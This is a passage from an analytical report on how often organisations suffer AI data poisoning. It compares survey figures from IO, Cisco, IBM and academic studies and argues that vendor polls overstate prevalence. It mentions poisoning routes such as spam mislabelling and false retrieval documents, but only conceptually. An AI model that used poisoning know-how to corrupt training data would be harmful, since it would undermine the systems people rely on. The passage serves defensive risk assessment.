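Company-commissioned polls give much higher figures. *The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025), written for the compliance-software company IO, reported that 26% of respondents' businesses had experienced AI data poisoning in the past 12 months, compared with only 19% for ransomware. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* repeated the 26% figure and noted that people had previously thought such attacks were more theoretical than widespread.

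Cisco (2025) reported in its *Cybersecurity Readiness Index* that 86% of organisations had experienced AI-related security incidents in the past year. In the breakdown by type, "data poisoning attempts" were at 38%, behind model theft or unauthorised access (43%) and AI-enhanced social engineering (42%) but ahead of prompt injection (35%). It is unclear whether the 38% refers to all organisations or only to those with an incident, in which case about 33% of all organisations would have seen an attempt.

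IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) covers 600 organisations that had suffered data breaches. According to ITPro's *AI breaches aren’t just a scare story any more*, 13% of them reported breaches involving their AI models or applications. This figure includes every kind of attack on AI, yet it is half of IO's figure for poisoning alone.

| Source | Who answered | What they were asked about | Figure |
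|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 139 people who work with machine learning | Any circumvention of their AI systems, with a description of the worst | 1.4% described poisoning |
| Muncaster, for IO | 3,001 information security staff in the UK and US | Types of security incident in the past 12 months | 26% chose poisoning |
| Cisco | 8,000 security and business leaders in 30 markets | Types of AI-related incident | 38% chose poisoning attempts |
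| IBM | 600 organisations with data breaches | Breaches involving AI models or applications | 13% for all such breaches |

The Cisco sample comes from Digitalisation World's *Alarming deficiencies in security readiness*.

Some of the gap between 1.4% and 26% could reflect a real increase in poisoning, since many more companies were building AI systems in 2025 than in 2022. Grosse and colleagues may also have undercounted, because participants described only their most severe case and nine gave no usable details. But even if all 24 people who reported a circumvention had experienced poisoning, the share would be 17.3%. That is still below IO's 26%, even though IO asked about only one year and the earlier survey asked about incidents at any time.

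The difference in how the survey questions were worded probably explains more of the gap. IO's respondents could choose poisoning from a list of incidents, while Grosse and colleagues asked people to describe what had happened. In their survey, 17.3% of participants said yes to the general question, but only 3.6% then described an attack on machine learning. Without such descriptions, IO can't distinguish deliberate corruption of training data from a bad batch of data or a false alarm.

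Definitions of poisoning also vary. CSO Online's *Poisoned truth* (2026) notes that experts use different terms depending on where the manipulation occurs. IO described poisoning in its press release as hackers corrupting the data that trains AI systems, but a respondent might also have counted a false document in a retrieval index, as OWASP does. Cisco's word "attempts" is broader still. The mail provider could truthfully report poisoning attempts every week, because some spammer is always marking spam as "not spam", even if those reports never change how the filter treats an email.

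Respondents would also have trouble knowing whether a model had been poisoned. An information security manager may hear that a model misbehaved without learning why, and even the model's developers have difficulty tracing the fault to deliberately altered examples. Yet 86% of IO's respondents felt prepared to detect, defend against and recover from data poisoning. Five years earlier, only three of the 25 organisations that answered Kumar and colleagues' question said they secured their machine-learning systems at all.

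Other results in the IO poll raise doubts about its accuracy. About 71% of respondents said their business had been fined in the past year for a data breach or a violation of data protection rules, which would mean regulators fine most businesses every year. The share who called having too many separate IT tools a challenge rose from 1% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, probably because the questionnaire or sample changed. The survey company Censuswide ran the poll, but IO paid for it and sells products to companies that worry about such incidents. Cisco and IBM also sell security products. Their figures could still be right, but none of the three vendors has a commercial reason to define incidents narrowly.

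The 26% is therefore weak evidence of how often poisoning happens. The share of companies whose own training data was deliberately corrupted is probably much lower, though two cases among 139 volunteers are too few to estimate it. Even IO's respondents did not seem to consider poisoning their main problem. Their leading concerns for the coming year were AI-generated misinformation (42%), AI phishing (38%) and employees' unapproved use of AI tools (34%), and Muncaster does not mention poisoning among the others.

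Polls about AI agents are even less informative about poisoning. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), from another security company, reports that 92% of security leaders are concerned about the security implications of AI agents in their workforce. Those leaders may have had in mind poisoning, prompt injection, leaked files or agents that make mistakes.

### What companies spend

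In 2020, only six of the 28 organisations Kumar and colleagues studied were ready to assign staff to attacks on machine learning, and all six were large organisations or government bodies. Ten organisations chose poisoning as their top attack, so at least four of those ten weren't ready to assign anyone to it.

Grosse and colleagues counted how many of seven protective measures each participant's organisation used, such as documentation, security testing and plans for responding to an incident. They did not ask about money. Organisations used more measures if they had experienced a circumvention, expected an attack or had used AI in production for longer. Company size made no significant difference. These measures protect against many problems, so the count doesn't measure how much effort went into preventing poisoning.

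Recent polls on security spending also do not separate poisoning from other threats. Muncaster reports that the share of respondents planning to raise spending on AI and machine-learning security by more than 25% was 25% in one chapter and 29% in another. According to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), 85% of breached organisations in IBM's 2026 report planned to spend more on security tools and governance. Some of the money will probably buy AI tools that detect ordinary attacks.

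A company with a limited budget may not need to fund defences against poisoning separately at first. IBM (2026) reports that about one in five organisations had an attack on their AI models or applications, and that 92% of those lacked proper AI access controls. The most expensive attacks on AI were model inversion, at an average of $6.07 million, and prompt injection, at $5.89 million. Access controls would also stop an intruder from editing the mail provider's training data. They would not stop the spammer with 500 accounts or the labellers who fear for their jobs, because these people are allowed to submit labels.
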